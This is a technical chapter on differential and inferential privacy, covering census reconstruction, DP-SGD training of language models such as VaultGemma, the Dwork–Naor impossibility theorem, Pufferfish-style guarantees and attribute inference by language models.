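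Cormode also tested the classifier on people whose records had not been used to build it. It was about as accurate for them as for the people whose records had been used, so withholding their data would have given people almost no protection from such predictions. But to make a prediction, an observer must already know several facts about the person, as the insurer knew that its customer smoked.

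### The census test

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. For the 2010 census, it had protected confidentiality mainly by swapping the records of selected households with those of nearby households that had the same numbers of adults and children. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, explain why the Bureau gave this up. In a simulated attack, its staff used a small part of the published 2010 tables to reconstruct individual records of location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. With some ages grouped into bands, 91.8% of the reconstructed records matched the confidential ones.

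Kenny et al. (2021), in *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting*, tested whether the new method also made it harder to predict a person's race or ethnicity. They used an established formula, which combines a name with a place of residence:

Pr(e | n, g) = Pr(n | e) × Pr(e | g) / Σ Pr(n | e′) × Pr(e′ | g)

Here e is an ethnic group, n a name and g a small area, and the sum runs over all groups e′. The term Pr(e | g), the group's share of the local population, comes from the census. Kenny et al. calculated it from the swapped 2010 release and from two trial versions of the 2010 census to which the Bureau had applied differential privacy. They compared the predictions with the race that about 5.8 million North Carolina voters reported when they registered. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions.

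| Names used | 2010 release with swapping | Private, ε = 12.2 | Private, ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| First and last | 12.1 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| First, middle and last | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

The Bureau later settled on ε = 19.61. A postscript to the preprint, *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), repeats the test with data from the final system and again finds no overall loss of accuracy.

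These values of ε are large. A setting of 12.2 allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 200,000, and 4.5 allows a factor of 90. The table gives some reason to doubt that the predictions survived only because the guarantee was so weak, since lowering ε from 12.2 to 4.5 raised the error rate by at most half a point. Cormode's experiment provides stronger evidence because it used values of ε a hundred times smaller. It also separates people who contributed data from people who did not, whereas many of the North Carolina voters must have been counted in 2010.

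In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied to the preprint that the predictor describes a relationship in the population, which differential privacy is meant to preserve. In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2023), the North Carolina team agreed that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy, but they also measured how much the census contributes to those predictions. Predictions that used last names and no detailed census data were wrong 40.9% of the time, compared with 15.5% with the differentially private release at ε = 19.61.

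Noise distorts patterns that few people share. In one New York school district, Kenny et al. found that predictions from the ε = 12.2 data overstated the number of White voters in many census blocks and understated the number of Black and Hispanic voters. They suggest this is partly because the system tends to add more error for a group that is a minority in its block.

### Training a language model privately

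A language model is not a table of counts, but developers can apply the same idea to every step of its training. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD:

1. Draw a random batch of examples from the training data.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would most quickly make the example's tokens more probable.
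3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed length C if it is longer than that.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise and adjust the weights by the result.

In symbols,

new weights = old weights + (η / B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + σ × C × Z]

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, ‖gᵢ‖ its length, η the size of the step, B the number of examples in the batch and Z a random draw from a bell curve for each weight. Clipping limits the sensitivity, because no example can push the weights by more than C. The number σ sets the noise in proportion to that limit. Each step uses up some privacy, and an accounting program calculates ε and δ for the whole run. By post-processing immunity, the guarantee then covers every answer that the finished model gives.

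Clipping without noise does not guarantee differential privacy, but it may still affect what a model memorises. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) therefore compares models trained with clipping alone, with clipping and noise, and with neither.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of the same name with one billion parameters. Google used DP-SGD throughout its pretraining, the main stage of training. Google trained it on the same data as the earlier Gemma 2 models, 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 examples each, and the privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

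With σ set to 0.61, the noise in any one direction in a step was typically 0.61 times the largest push that a single example could give. If all the examples in a batch pushed in the same direction, their combined push could be 518,000 times as large as one example's. As in the smoking study, the noise is large enough to obscure an individual contribution but far too small to obscure one that many examples share.

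The protection depends on what counts as a record. In a census, a record can hold everything one person reported. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or a piece of a long one. Some documents entered the data up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. If the page with the woman's address went in seven times, the limit on its total effect would rise from a factor of e², about 7, to as much as e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, and δ would grow too. Other pages with the same address would weaken the protection further.

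A developer could instead choose the user as the unit and treat everything one person wrote as a single record. This suits messages from a phone app, where each account has an owner. It is much harder with a web crawl, which rarely shows who wrote each page, and someone else may have written a page about the woman. Even a perfect grouping would not protect the commuter.

Many developers apply DP-SGD only to fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to new data. Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters using the software library behind VaultGemma, according to the library's paper, *JAX-Privacy* (2026). Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning protects only the new data and does not erase what a model memorised in pretraining. Private fine-tuning also leaves general knowledge in place. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially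 Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model GPT-J with and without differential privacy, then had it write articles on topics from its original training. They found no significant difference in the articles' accuracy. A company that privately fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages should therefore expect the model to keep the knowledge it uses to profile people.

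### What VaultGemma has and has not learned

At ε = 2, the bound e^ε − 1 is far above 100 percentage points, so measurements of what VaultGemma memorised matter as much as the formal guarantee. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact copies and no copies with up to 10% of the text changed. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

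VaultGemma also scored much lower on factual trivia, getting 11.2% on TriviaQA compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. The gap was only three points (46.2% against 49.3%) on Social IQa, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. This roughly fits the idea that noise mostly destroys facts that appear in few places, although multiple-choice tests also narrow gaps because guesses are sometimes right.

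Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it under private training. They taught the small model GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated each up to 60 times in every one of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. These thresholds do not apply directly to VaultGemma, which trained on much larger batches and can answer some trivia questions at ε = 2, but a stricter guarantee should still require a fact to appear more often.

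Private training could therefore make some inferences less accurate. A privately trained model may miss a clue that depends on the name of an obscure local drink, because few pages mention the drink. It is more likely to learn about hook turns, which many people have described, or that American children start first grade at about six. Any such protection is a side effect of the model's ignorance, which would also make it worse at answering harmless questions about the drink. The protection would shrink as developers learned to train more capable private models.

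Nobody appears to have published a test of how well a privately trained language model infers personal attributes. Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation and general ability, and Ramesh and colleagues tested it for factual accuracy. A direct experiment would give VaultGemma and an ordinary model the SynthPAI comments and compare their guesses. The two models would need about the same general ability, since a weaker model guesses less well whether or not it was trained privately. Both might do poorly, because small models are weak at this kind of inference.

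## Why no useful release can prevent all inference

Differential privacy lets the insurer draw conclusions about its customer because its designers first sought a stronger guarantee and found it impossible. In *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, Dwork and Smith (2009) recall that the early work aimed at databases that would not help anyone compromise any individual's privacy. The researchers could not prove this for observers with arbitrary auxiliary information, meaning anything an observer knows from other sources. Dwork then proved that no useful database can meet this goal. Her proof concerns statistical databases, but the reasoning applies to anything people can learn from, including a language model.

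### Dalenius's goal

The statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed much the same goal in 1977. He wrote that access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. An observer's belief about each person should be the same after access (the posterior) as before it (the prior). This is the strictest form of inferential privacy, the family of guarantees that limit how much an observer's beliefs about a person may change.

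Government statisticians already suspected that the goal was out of reach. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology noted in its *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), to which Dalenius contributed, that any table about a population is likely to reduce uncertainty about people known to belong to it. The committee warned that removing all risk would drastically curtail or end statistical releases.

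Cryptographers reached a similar goal for encryption a few years later. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the contents of a well-encrypted message. Dwork explains in *Differential Privacy* (2006) why databases are different. An encrypted message can be useful to its recipient and useless to an eavesdropper because only the recipient has the key. A published table has no key, so the researcher and the snoop read the same numbers, and they may be the same person.

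### A height and an average

Dwork's example involves the American radio host Terry Gross. Suppose that a person's exact height is a secret, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Without knowing that average, the observer learns little about her height. But if the database gives the average as, say, 66 inches, the observer learns that Gross is 64 inches tall.

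The observer can infer Gross's height even if she is not in the database. The database only has to supply the Lithuanian average, which would be the same if nobody had ever measured her.

Differential privacy would hardly change the result. Suppose the average covers 10,000 women, with recorded heights between 40 and 90 inches. Changing one record can then move the average by at most 50/10,000, or 0.005 inches. At ε = 0.1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.05 inches, so the observer could usually still estimate Gross's height to within a tenth of an inch.

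### The theorem

Dwork's 2006 paper contains the first general proof. Dwork and Naor give a fuller version in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010). They represent what a release teaches as w, a list of yes-or-no answers about the data. A release is useful if readers can learn most of w from it but could not have predicted w beforehand. So the theorem does not cover releases that are empty or pure noise, which protect everybody.

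A privacy breach is a string of bits, y, that exposes a secret in the database. It must be possible to find y with the data but hard to find it without the data, since otherwise there would be no privacy to lose.

The theorem compares two parties who try to produce y. The observer has the release and a piece of auxiliary information, z. The simulator has z but no access to the release. Both know the statistical distribution that the database came from. If Dalenius's goal held, some simulator would do about as well as the observer whatever z was. Dwork and Naor prove that for any useful release, under some technical conditions, there is a z for which every simulator does far worse:

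P(observer finds y) − P(simulator finds y) ≥ 1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ)

Here ℓ is the length of the secret in bits, γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of that length, μ is the best chance of finding the secret from the release without z, and η is a small error from one step of the proof. Suppose γ, μ and η are each 1% and the secret is 20 bits long, which is enough to pick out one address among a million. The observer's chance of success is then at least 97 percentage points higher than the simulator's.

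### How the masking works

The proof constructs z. It imagines an informant who has seen the whole database and knows what the release will teach. The informant prepares the auxiliary information as follows:

1. Choose a secret y from the database.
2. Work out w, the answers that readers will learn from the release.
3. Use a random seed s to condense w into a string r, as long as y, that looks random to anyone who does not know w.
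4. Mask the secret by flipping each bit of y wherever r has a 1. The result is written y ⊕ r.
5. Give the observer z, which consists of s and y ⊕ r.

If the secret y is 1011 and the mask r is 0110, the masked secret is 1101. The observer learns w from the release, uses it with s to compute r, and flips the same bits back to recover 1011. The simulator has s and 1101 but not w. Without w, every r is almost equally likely, so 1101 fits all sixteen possible secrets about equally well.

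Cryptographers call this kind of mask a one-time pad. The release is its key, so anyone who can read the release has the key. In the height example, the Lithuanian average is the key and "two inches shorter" is the masked secret, with subtraction in place of bit-flipping.

The mask works only if w is unpredictable enough. Dwork and Naor measure this by min-entropy:

H∞(w) = −log₂(probability of the most likely value of w)

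If the best possible guess at w would be right one time in 1,024, w has 10 bits of min-entropy. Dwork and Naor require the min-entropy to be somewhat more than three times the length of the secret. They need the margin because part of the published answers, w, may be predictable from the secret, y. A release that reveals very little can therefore mask only a short secret. The formula also gives no guarantee for a single yes-or-no secret, since anyone can guess one correctly at least half the time.

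If the release contains random noise, the informant can't know exactly which answers the observer will see. Dwork and Naor solve this with a technique related to error-correcting codes. The informant adds a correction string to z, which lets the observer compute the same r from slightly different answers. The theorem therefore also covers differentially private releases, as long as they remain accurate enough to be useful. Limits on computing power don't prevent the inference either, because masking and unmasking a secret take little computation if the informant can find it efficiently.

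### No free lunch

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published the "no free lunch" theorem, a different impossibility result that does not assume an informant. According to the summary in Machanavajjhala's *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (2012), nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the observer already knows.

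One of their examples concerns a patient, Bob, whose medical record is perfectly correlated with those of many others. Suppose an observer is sure that either all 1,000 people in Bob's village carry a condition or none of them does. A hospital publishes the number of carriers with ε = 0.1, so the noise is typically about 14. The observer can conclude from any count near 1,000 that Bob is a carrier, although his record contributed only 1 to it. Hiding his status from this observer would require noise with a scale of about 1,000/0.1, or 10,000, which would make the count useless.

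The general reason appears in Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. They measure how much an output t can multiply the probability that an observer gives to any database x. If the observer may start with any prior at all, the ceiling on this factor is

max P(x | t) / P(x) = max Pr[A(x) = t] / Pr[A(y) = t]

where the maximum on the left covers all priors, databases and outputs, and the one on the right covers all outputs and all pairs of databases x and y. Differential privacy limits the ratio on the right only for databases that differ in one record. A guarantee against every prior has to limit it for every pair. A database in which everyone is ill must then produce nearly the same results as one in which everyone is well, and nobody can learn much from such results.

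Saeidian and colleagues also explain how the two theorems differ. In Dwork and Naor's theorem, the damage comes from the extra hint z, so the theorem holds even if everyone shares a single, correct prior. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's theorem involves no hint, and the damage comes from what the observer believes about how people's records are related. A hospital can avoid this second problem by assuming, as several later definitions do, that no observer holds beliefs like those about Bob's village, but that assumption would not protect Terry Gross from someone who has heard the remark about her height.

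### Is the hint too contrived?

An informant who knows a secret could tell the observer directly and has no obvious reason to mask it first. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". They conclude only that a useful release cannot prevent every disclosure, not that studying disclosure limits is pointless.

Dwork and Smith concede that the height story is also contrived, but they cite real cases in which researchers combined a release with outside information, for example to identify people in a health insurer's data and in Netflix film ratings. These cases show how varied outside information can be. They are weaker evidence for the height problem, because the attacks exposed people through their own records, and differential privacy limits attacks of that kind.

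In *Inferential or Differential*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) question whether the hint is innocent. If you hear that somebody takes HIV tests ten times as often as average, you have learned something sensitive even if you don't know the average. A human observer understands what that suggests, but in the proof, all that matters is whether the simulator can produce the secret itself. On this view, the breach comes from the hint rather than the database.

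The objection is sound for the HIV remark, and probably for many everyday hints. It does not affect the proof, because the string 1101 means nothing to a human either. But it does show that only the artificial hints are certain to be harmless alone. The theorem does not show that natural hints become much more revealing when combined with a useful release.

Wang and colleagues' main example is a hospital that answers questions about how many of its patients fit a description. An observer knows that Alice is a female patient who lives in a certain postcode. The hospital reports that 100 of its patients are women from that postcode and that 99 of them have HIV, so the observer concludes that Alice almost certainly has HIV. Without Alice's record, the hospital would report 99 women, at least 98 of them with HIV, and the observer would reach the same conclusion. The inference requires no masking,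 and Alice's sex and postcode are not sensitive in themselves.

As in the smoking study, adding Laplace noise to both counts would help only if the group were small. With ε = 0.1 for each count, Wang and colleagues' formula puts the typical error in the share at about 20 percentage points for 100 women and 2 points for 1,000.

The same argument works for any correlation between a visible trait and a hidden one. Suppose an observer believes that the share of people with the visible trait who also have the hidden one is *a*, and a release corrects this share to *b*. If the observer knows that Alice has the visible trait, and nothing else relevant, their estimate of the probability that she has the hidden one must also move from *a* to *b*.

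This ordinary kind of inference requires only a known correlation and one visible trait. It changes the estimate by b − a, instead of the nearly 100 percentage points in the theorem, and a weak correlation may change it little. But the change can still be large. In the invented figures for the Melbourne commuter, knowing how hook turns are distributed raises the estimate from 1% to 91%.

### From databases to language models

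Each part of the theorem has a counterpart when someone uses a language model to profile a writer.

| Part of the theorem | Gross's height | The commuter's city |
|---|---|---|
| Useful release | The published averages | The trained model |
| What it teaches | The height of the average Lithuanian woman | Where drivers make hook turns |
| Auxiliary information | "Two inches shorter" | The forum comment |
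| Secret | 64 inches | Melbourne |
| Simulator | Someone who has heard the remark but not the average | Someone who has read the comment but has no model and does not know about hook turns |

Whenever people write, they produce auxiliary information that a language model can use, so nobody has to prepare it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* notes that everyday conversations with chatbots routinely contain personal details that together reveal unexpected things. People sometimes edit such details out by hand, but *Beyond PII* reports that they often fall short because the work is tedious.

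The comparison is looser in one respect, because Dwork and Smith stipulate that nobody could feasibly find the average heights without the database, whereas anyone can look up hook turns and a reader from Melbourne already knows about them. If "could not be learned without access" means that there is no other way to learn the information, the model did not violate Dalenius's goal in the commuter's case. The model violated it only if the phrase also covers what an observer would never have had the time or knowledge to work out. The second reading seems more relevant to privacy, because Staab and colleagues estimate that models make profiling much cheaper and faster.

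A language model can also write text that lets a reader infer a sensitive fact. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested five current models as personal assistants that answer messages for a user. Each assistant had notes about an invented person, including three that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. It then replied to a routine request about travel, meals or scheduling. In one example, the assistant asks a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The reply doesn't mention diabetes, but the coordinator can infer it.

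A separate model played the recipient and guessed the sensitive fact from the request and the reply. Huang and colleagues sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if the fact was among the recipient's top three guesses for any of them. They subtracted the rate at which the recipient named the same fact when the assistant had no sensitive notes. The table shows the results, in percent, for assistants instructed to protect privacy.

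| Assistant | Reply named the fact | Recipient could infer or read it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

The assistant had five chances to leak in each case, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. But the test covered only tasks the assistant could complete without accommodating any need stated in the sensitive notes, so the leaks were avoidable.

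Huang and colleagues' control removed the clues but left the recipient's general knowledge in place, whereas the theorem's simulator has the clues but lacks that knowledge. Their results show that the clues matter, but not how much the recipient gained from being a language model, since many people would also connect a low-sugar breakfast and refrigerated medicine with diabetes.

### Promises the theorem leaves open

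A developer cannot truthfully promise that nobody will learn anything new about any person from a useful model. This is true of any training method, because Dwork and Naor assume nothing about how the release was produced. Adding noise, deleting data or retraining would let the developer keep that promise only if it made the model useless.

The theorem shows that some hint exists for every useful release, but not every observer has such a hint. A developer may therefore still be able to make a narrower promise about observers whose background knowledge is limited. That promise depends on whether the developer has judged their knowledge correctly.

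A promise can also cover only some facts. Saeidian and colleagues propose protecting facts that are hard to predict even for someone who knows the true distribution of the data, and letting a release reveal the rest. They prove that if a release limits how much any output can raise the probability of any database under that distribution, no observer can become certain of a sufficiently unpredictable fact, whatever prior they hold over the possible databases. A random identifier would be unpredictable enough. Gross's height would not, because someone who knew the true average and had heard the remark could work it out without the release, so Saeidian and colleagues do not count its disclosure as a privacy breach. The promise excludes the commuter's city for the same reason. Even for protected facts, the result rules out only certainty, and an observer who is 99% sure may be just as dangerous.

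Dwork and Naor's theorem concerns what an observer can learn. It does not limit promises about conduct, such as rules on what a model may tell a user or what people may do with an inference.

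## Guarantees that assume limits on what the observer knows

A guarantee that assumes observers have limited background knowledge must state which beliefs they may hold. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) derives limits on how much a differentially private output can change an observer's beliefs under such assumptions. The limits depend on how closely the observer thinks people's records are related.

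### A limit on the change in odds

Ghosh and Kleinberg define inferential privacy through odds. If an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a woman named Athena is ill, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A release satisfies ν-inferential privacy for Athena if, whatever the output,

posterior odds ≤ e^ν × prior odds

and the same holds for the odds that she is well. The number ν (nu) limits the whole change from prior to posterior, which Dalenius wanted to keep at zero. At ν = 0.1 the odds can grow by a factor of at most 1.105, so 20% could rise to about 21.6%.

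Bayes' rule shows what determines the change:

posterior odds / prior odds = Pr[A(X) = t | Athena is ill] / Pr[A(X) = t | Athena is well]

Here A is the algorithm, t its output and X the database, which the observer does not know. Differential privacy bounds a ratio similar to the one on the right-hand side, but for databases that differ only in Athena's record. Here the other records may differ too, because an observer who learns that Athena is ill may revise their guesses about everyone else. If the observer considers the records independent, they make no such revision, so the numerator and denominator average over the same possibilities for the other records. Differential privacy caps the ratio at e^ε for each possibility, so it also caps the ratio of the averages, and ν equals ε.

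Only an observer who is already certain of the disease rate can treat the participants' records as independent. For that observer, a release with ε = 0.1 changes the odds on any one participant by a factor of at most 1.105. The insurer that had never connected smoking with lung disease did not treat the smokers' records as independent, since each ill participant raised its estimate for the others. Its odds for the customer went from 1:99 to 15:85, a factor of about 17, at the same ε. The guarantee therefore does not cover people who read the study to find out about smoking.

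### Twins, clones and relatives

Suppose that Athena has an identical twin, Adina, and that their records always match. Write 1 for ill and 0 for well. The database can contain (0,0) or (1,1) for the twins but never (1,0), so the observer has to compare two databases that differ in two records. Differential privacy limits each step between them:

Pr[t | (0,0)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[t | (1,0)] ≤ e^2ε × Pr[t | (1,1)]

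Athena's guarantee is therefore 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the odds can change by a factor of up to 1.22 instead of 1.105. With n clones in the database, the guarantee weakens to nε. For the 1,000 perfectly correlated records of Bob's village, nε is 100, which gives effectively no protection.

Even the standard method of adding Laplace noise to a count can cause these losses. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that for yes-or-no records with a strong form of positive correlation, this method reveals as much about Athena as any ε-differentially private algorithm can.

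Most relatives resemble each other less than twins do. Ghosh and Kleinberg's second theorem covers such weaker ties. They define the influence of one person on another as half the natural logarithm of a factor. The factor is the most that changing the first person's record, with all others fixed, can multiply the probability of any value of the second person's record. If the influences on each person add up to at most 1 − δ, then

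ν ≤ 2ε / δ

This δ measures how far the correlations are from a danger point, and is unrelated to the δ in (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For ε = 0.1, the odds can change by a factor of about 1.5 when δ is 0.5, and by a factor of about 55 when δ is 0.05.

The bound can fail quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose everyone in a database has several relatives there, and each relative's record can change the probabilities for a person by a factor of at most 1.2. Each relative then has an influence of about 0.09. The odds on anyone can change by a factor of at most 1.4 if everyone has five relatives, and at most 9.6 if everyone has ten. With eleven, the influences add up to slightly more than 1, so the theorem gives no limit.

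The theorem may be too pessimistic in a particular case, but Ghosh and Kleinberg construct a family-tree pattern of correlations in which ν does grow in proportion to ε/δ. They also prove that a small change in the correlations or in ε can sometimes change the inferential guarantee enormously, much as a small change in temperature can make a magnet lose its magnetism.

A data holder who knows δ can compensate by setting ε to δν/2. To keep ν at 0.1 when δ is 0.05, ε has to be 0.0025, which raises the scale of the noise on a count from 10 to 400. That much noise is tolerable in a national statistic but not in one for a village.

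### Stating the assumptions in Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who proved the "no free lunch" theorem, also designed a framework called Pufferfish for stating such assumptions openly. The data holder specifies three things:

- the secrets, which are statements that the data might reveal, such as "Alice has flu"
- the pairs of secrets that an observer should be unable to tell apart, such as "Alice has flu" and "Alice does not have flu"
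- the allowed priors, which are the beliefs about the data that the guarantee covers.

An algorithm satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every allowed prior θ, every listed pair s and s′, in either order, and every output t,

Pr[A(X) = t | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X) = t | s′, θ]

The probabilities reflect both the observer's uncertainty about the data and the algorithm's random choices. By Bayes' rule, the release can then change the odds between s and s′ by a factor of at most e^ε.

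*Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) notes that this framework yields differential privacy when every prior is allowed, the secrets are whole databases, and the secret pairs are any two databases that differ in one record. This version needs no assumptions, but it only stops an observer from distinguishing two complete databases. If the secrets are facts about individuals, differential privacy provides the guarantee only for priors that treat the records as independent.

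Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025), in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, found that researchers often confuse the two versions when they publish data about social networks. Many papers state that differential privacy for single connections stops an observer from inferring any one connection. Hehir and colleagues give the counterexample of a hive with two queens, in which every other pair of insects is more likely to cooperate if the queens do. For example, if the hive has 1,000 insects and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, about 150,000 pairs cooperate when the queens do and about 100,000 when they do not. Noise with a typical size of 14 hides any one pair's contribution to the count, but anyone who knows how the hive works can still tell from the count whether the queens cooperate.

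### Choosing the noise for correlated records

To satisfy Pufferfish, an algorithm must hide everything in the output that depends on the secret, including its effect on other people's records. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) introduced the first method that works for any choice of secrets and priors. The method is called the Wasserstein Mechanism, after a measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

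In their example, a database lists whether each of four people in close contact has flu, and the data holder wants to publish the total. The allowed prior gives probabilities of 10%, 15%, 50%, 15% and 10% to totals of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The method has three steps:

1. Work out the distribution of the total if Alice is well, and again if she is ill.
2. Find the way of turning the first distribution into the second that keeps the longest move of any piece of probability as short as possible. Call the length of that move W.
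3. Add Laplace noise with scale W/ε to the true total.

If Alice is well, the total is 0 with probability 20%, 1 with 22.5%, 2 with 50% and 3 with 7.5%. If she is ill, the same percentages apply to totals of 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Turning one distribution into the other doesn't require moving any probability by more than 2, so the noise scale is 2/ε. Ordinary differential privacy would use 1/ε, which is too little to hide Alice's flu from someone who knows how it spreads. Protecting all four people as a single group would take 4/ε.

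When there are several pairs of secrets or several allowed priors, the method uses the largest W among them. Adding priors to the list can therefore raise the noise but never lower it.

A short list of priors may leave out a real observer's beliefs. Song and colleagues prove that the guarantee then weakens gradually. If the closest prior on the list assigns every dataset, given a secret, a probability within a factor of k of the observer's, the limit on the change in odds grows from e^ε to k² × e^ε. A 10% error raises a limit of 1.1 to about 1.3, and a threefold error raises it to about 10.

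### Repeated releases

Differential privacy weakens predictably over repeated releases, but Pufferfish may not. In February 2026, Bai, He and colleagues showed how badly it can fail in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*. Suppose the only secret is whether Bob has cancer, and an algorithm publishes the real dataset side by side with a decoy, drawn at random from the datasets in which the answer about Bob is the opposite. The real dataset goes on the left if Bob has cancer and on the right if he doesn't.

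The algorithm releases the real dataset with a decoy, always putting the one in which Bob has cancer on the left and the one in which he does not on the right. Under the assumed prior, the pair is equally likely whether or not Bob is ill, so the odds do not change and the measured loss is zero. But if the algorithm runs again, the real dataset stays the same while the decoy will probably change. Two releases can therefore expose the whole real dataset, including Bob's diagnosis.

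Nobody would publish data this way, and Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological. But the examples prove that the definition does not rule out such a collapse, and the obvious repairs do not rule it out either. Bai and colleagues built similar algorithms for a case in which every entry in the dataset is a secret, and for one with many similar priors. Each algorithm needs three runs on average to reveal what it should protect.

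They then ask what would prevent the collapse. For any finite set of possible datasets, they prove that the losses from Pufferfish algorithms add up predictably only if the algorithms satisfy extra inequalities. If these inequalities must also hold after any further processing of the output, each has to take the form used in differential privacy. Anyone who wants a Pufferfish guarantee to hold over several releases should therefore start from a differentially private algorithm.

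Bai and colleagues also give a formula for converting one guarantee into the other:

ε for Pufferfish = b × ε for differential privacy + a

Here b is the number of entries most closely tied to the secret, and a is an upper bound on the logarithm of the factor by which the secret can change the probability of any set of values for the other entries. Suppose Bob's illness mainly affects his household of five, and can change the probability of any set of records outside it by a factor of at most 1.35, so that a is 0.3. An algorithm with ε = 0.1 then gives a Pufferfish guarantee of 5 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8, which lets the odds change by a factor of up to 2.2. A second release with the same ε raises the total to 1.3 rather than 1.6, because a counts only once.

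### Hiding a property of the whole dataset

A hospital may want to hide its death rate, and a company may want to hide the mix of customers it targets, but differential privacy leaves such patterns visible. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) uses Pufferfish to protect them. One version of its definition hides a property of the dataset itself, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the population. The other version hides a property of the population or process that the data came from.

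For the first version, the noise depends on how much the published answer would tell a reader about the hidden property:

sensitivity = max | E[F(X) | property = a] − E[F(X) | property = b] |

F(X) is the answer, E is its expected value, and the maximum covers all allowed priors and all pairs of values a and b. Suppose a school wants to publish its students' average weight without revealing their average family income. If weight and income are unrelated, the sensitivity is zero and the school can publish the exact average. The more closely they are related, the more noise the school has to add.

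The amount of noise needed also depends on how much the data holder claims to know. In an example by Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, a dataset records a visible trait and a hidden trait for four people. The data holder publishes how many have the visible trait and wants to protect how many have the hidden one. A noise scale of 1/ε is enough if the visible trait has a probability between 40% and 60% both for people with the hidden trait and for people without it. For a range of 30% to 70%, the scale is 2/ε. If the data holder assumes nothing about the relationship between the traits, the scale is 4/ε, which at ε = 1 equals the largest possible count.

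These drawbacks are acceptable when the protected property has little to do with the purpose of the release. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) tested a related approach on real datasets, including against an attack designed to extract such properties. But if the property is what readers want to learn, as with the disease rate in the smoking study, hiding it defeats the purpose of publishing.

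### Why the assumptions fail for a language model

In the Melbourne commuter example, the trained model is what Pufferfish calls the release, and "lives in Melbourne" is the secret. The observer has the commuter's comment and has never heard of hook turns. In the invented figures, a commuter in Melbourne is 1,000 times as likely to mention a hook turn as one elsewhere. Once the observer learns this from the model, their odds that the commuter lives in Melbourne rise by a factor of 1,000, which corresponds to a ν of about 6.9. A developer who wants to promise ν = 0.1 has to decide whether the allowed priors include this observer's.

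Suppose the developer limits the promise to observers who already know where drivers make hook turns. Those people were 91% sure of the city before they used the model, so the promise holds for them. It is false for everyone who needs the model's help to work out the city, whose beliefs the model changes most. Excluding observers who have seen the comment does not help either, because anyone who uses a model to profile a writer starts by giving it the writer's text.

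If the developer includes the observer in the guarantee, the model has to give nearly the same answers whether its training data place hook turns in Melbourne or in Sydney. This amounts to attribute privacy for a fact about traffic. The developer would have to do the same for every other fact that could serve as a clue, which would leave the model with little general knowledge.

*Formal Privacy for Partially Private Data* (Seeman, Reimherr and Slavkovic, 2022) describes the same trade-off for data holders who have already published some information without noise. Its version of Pufferfish takes the published information as given, and its guarantee covers only later releases. Data holders must specify how the public information might relate to the confidential data. If they allow for too many possible relationships, few algorithms, if any, meet the definition.

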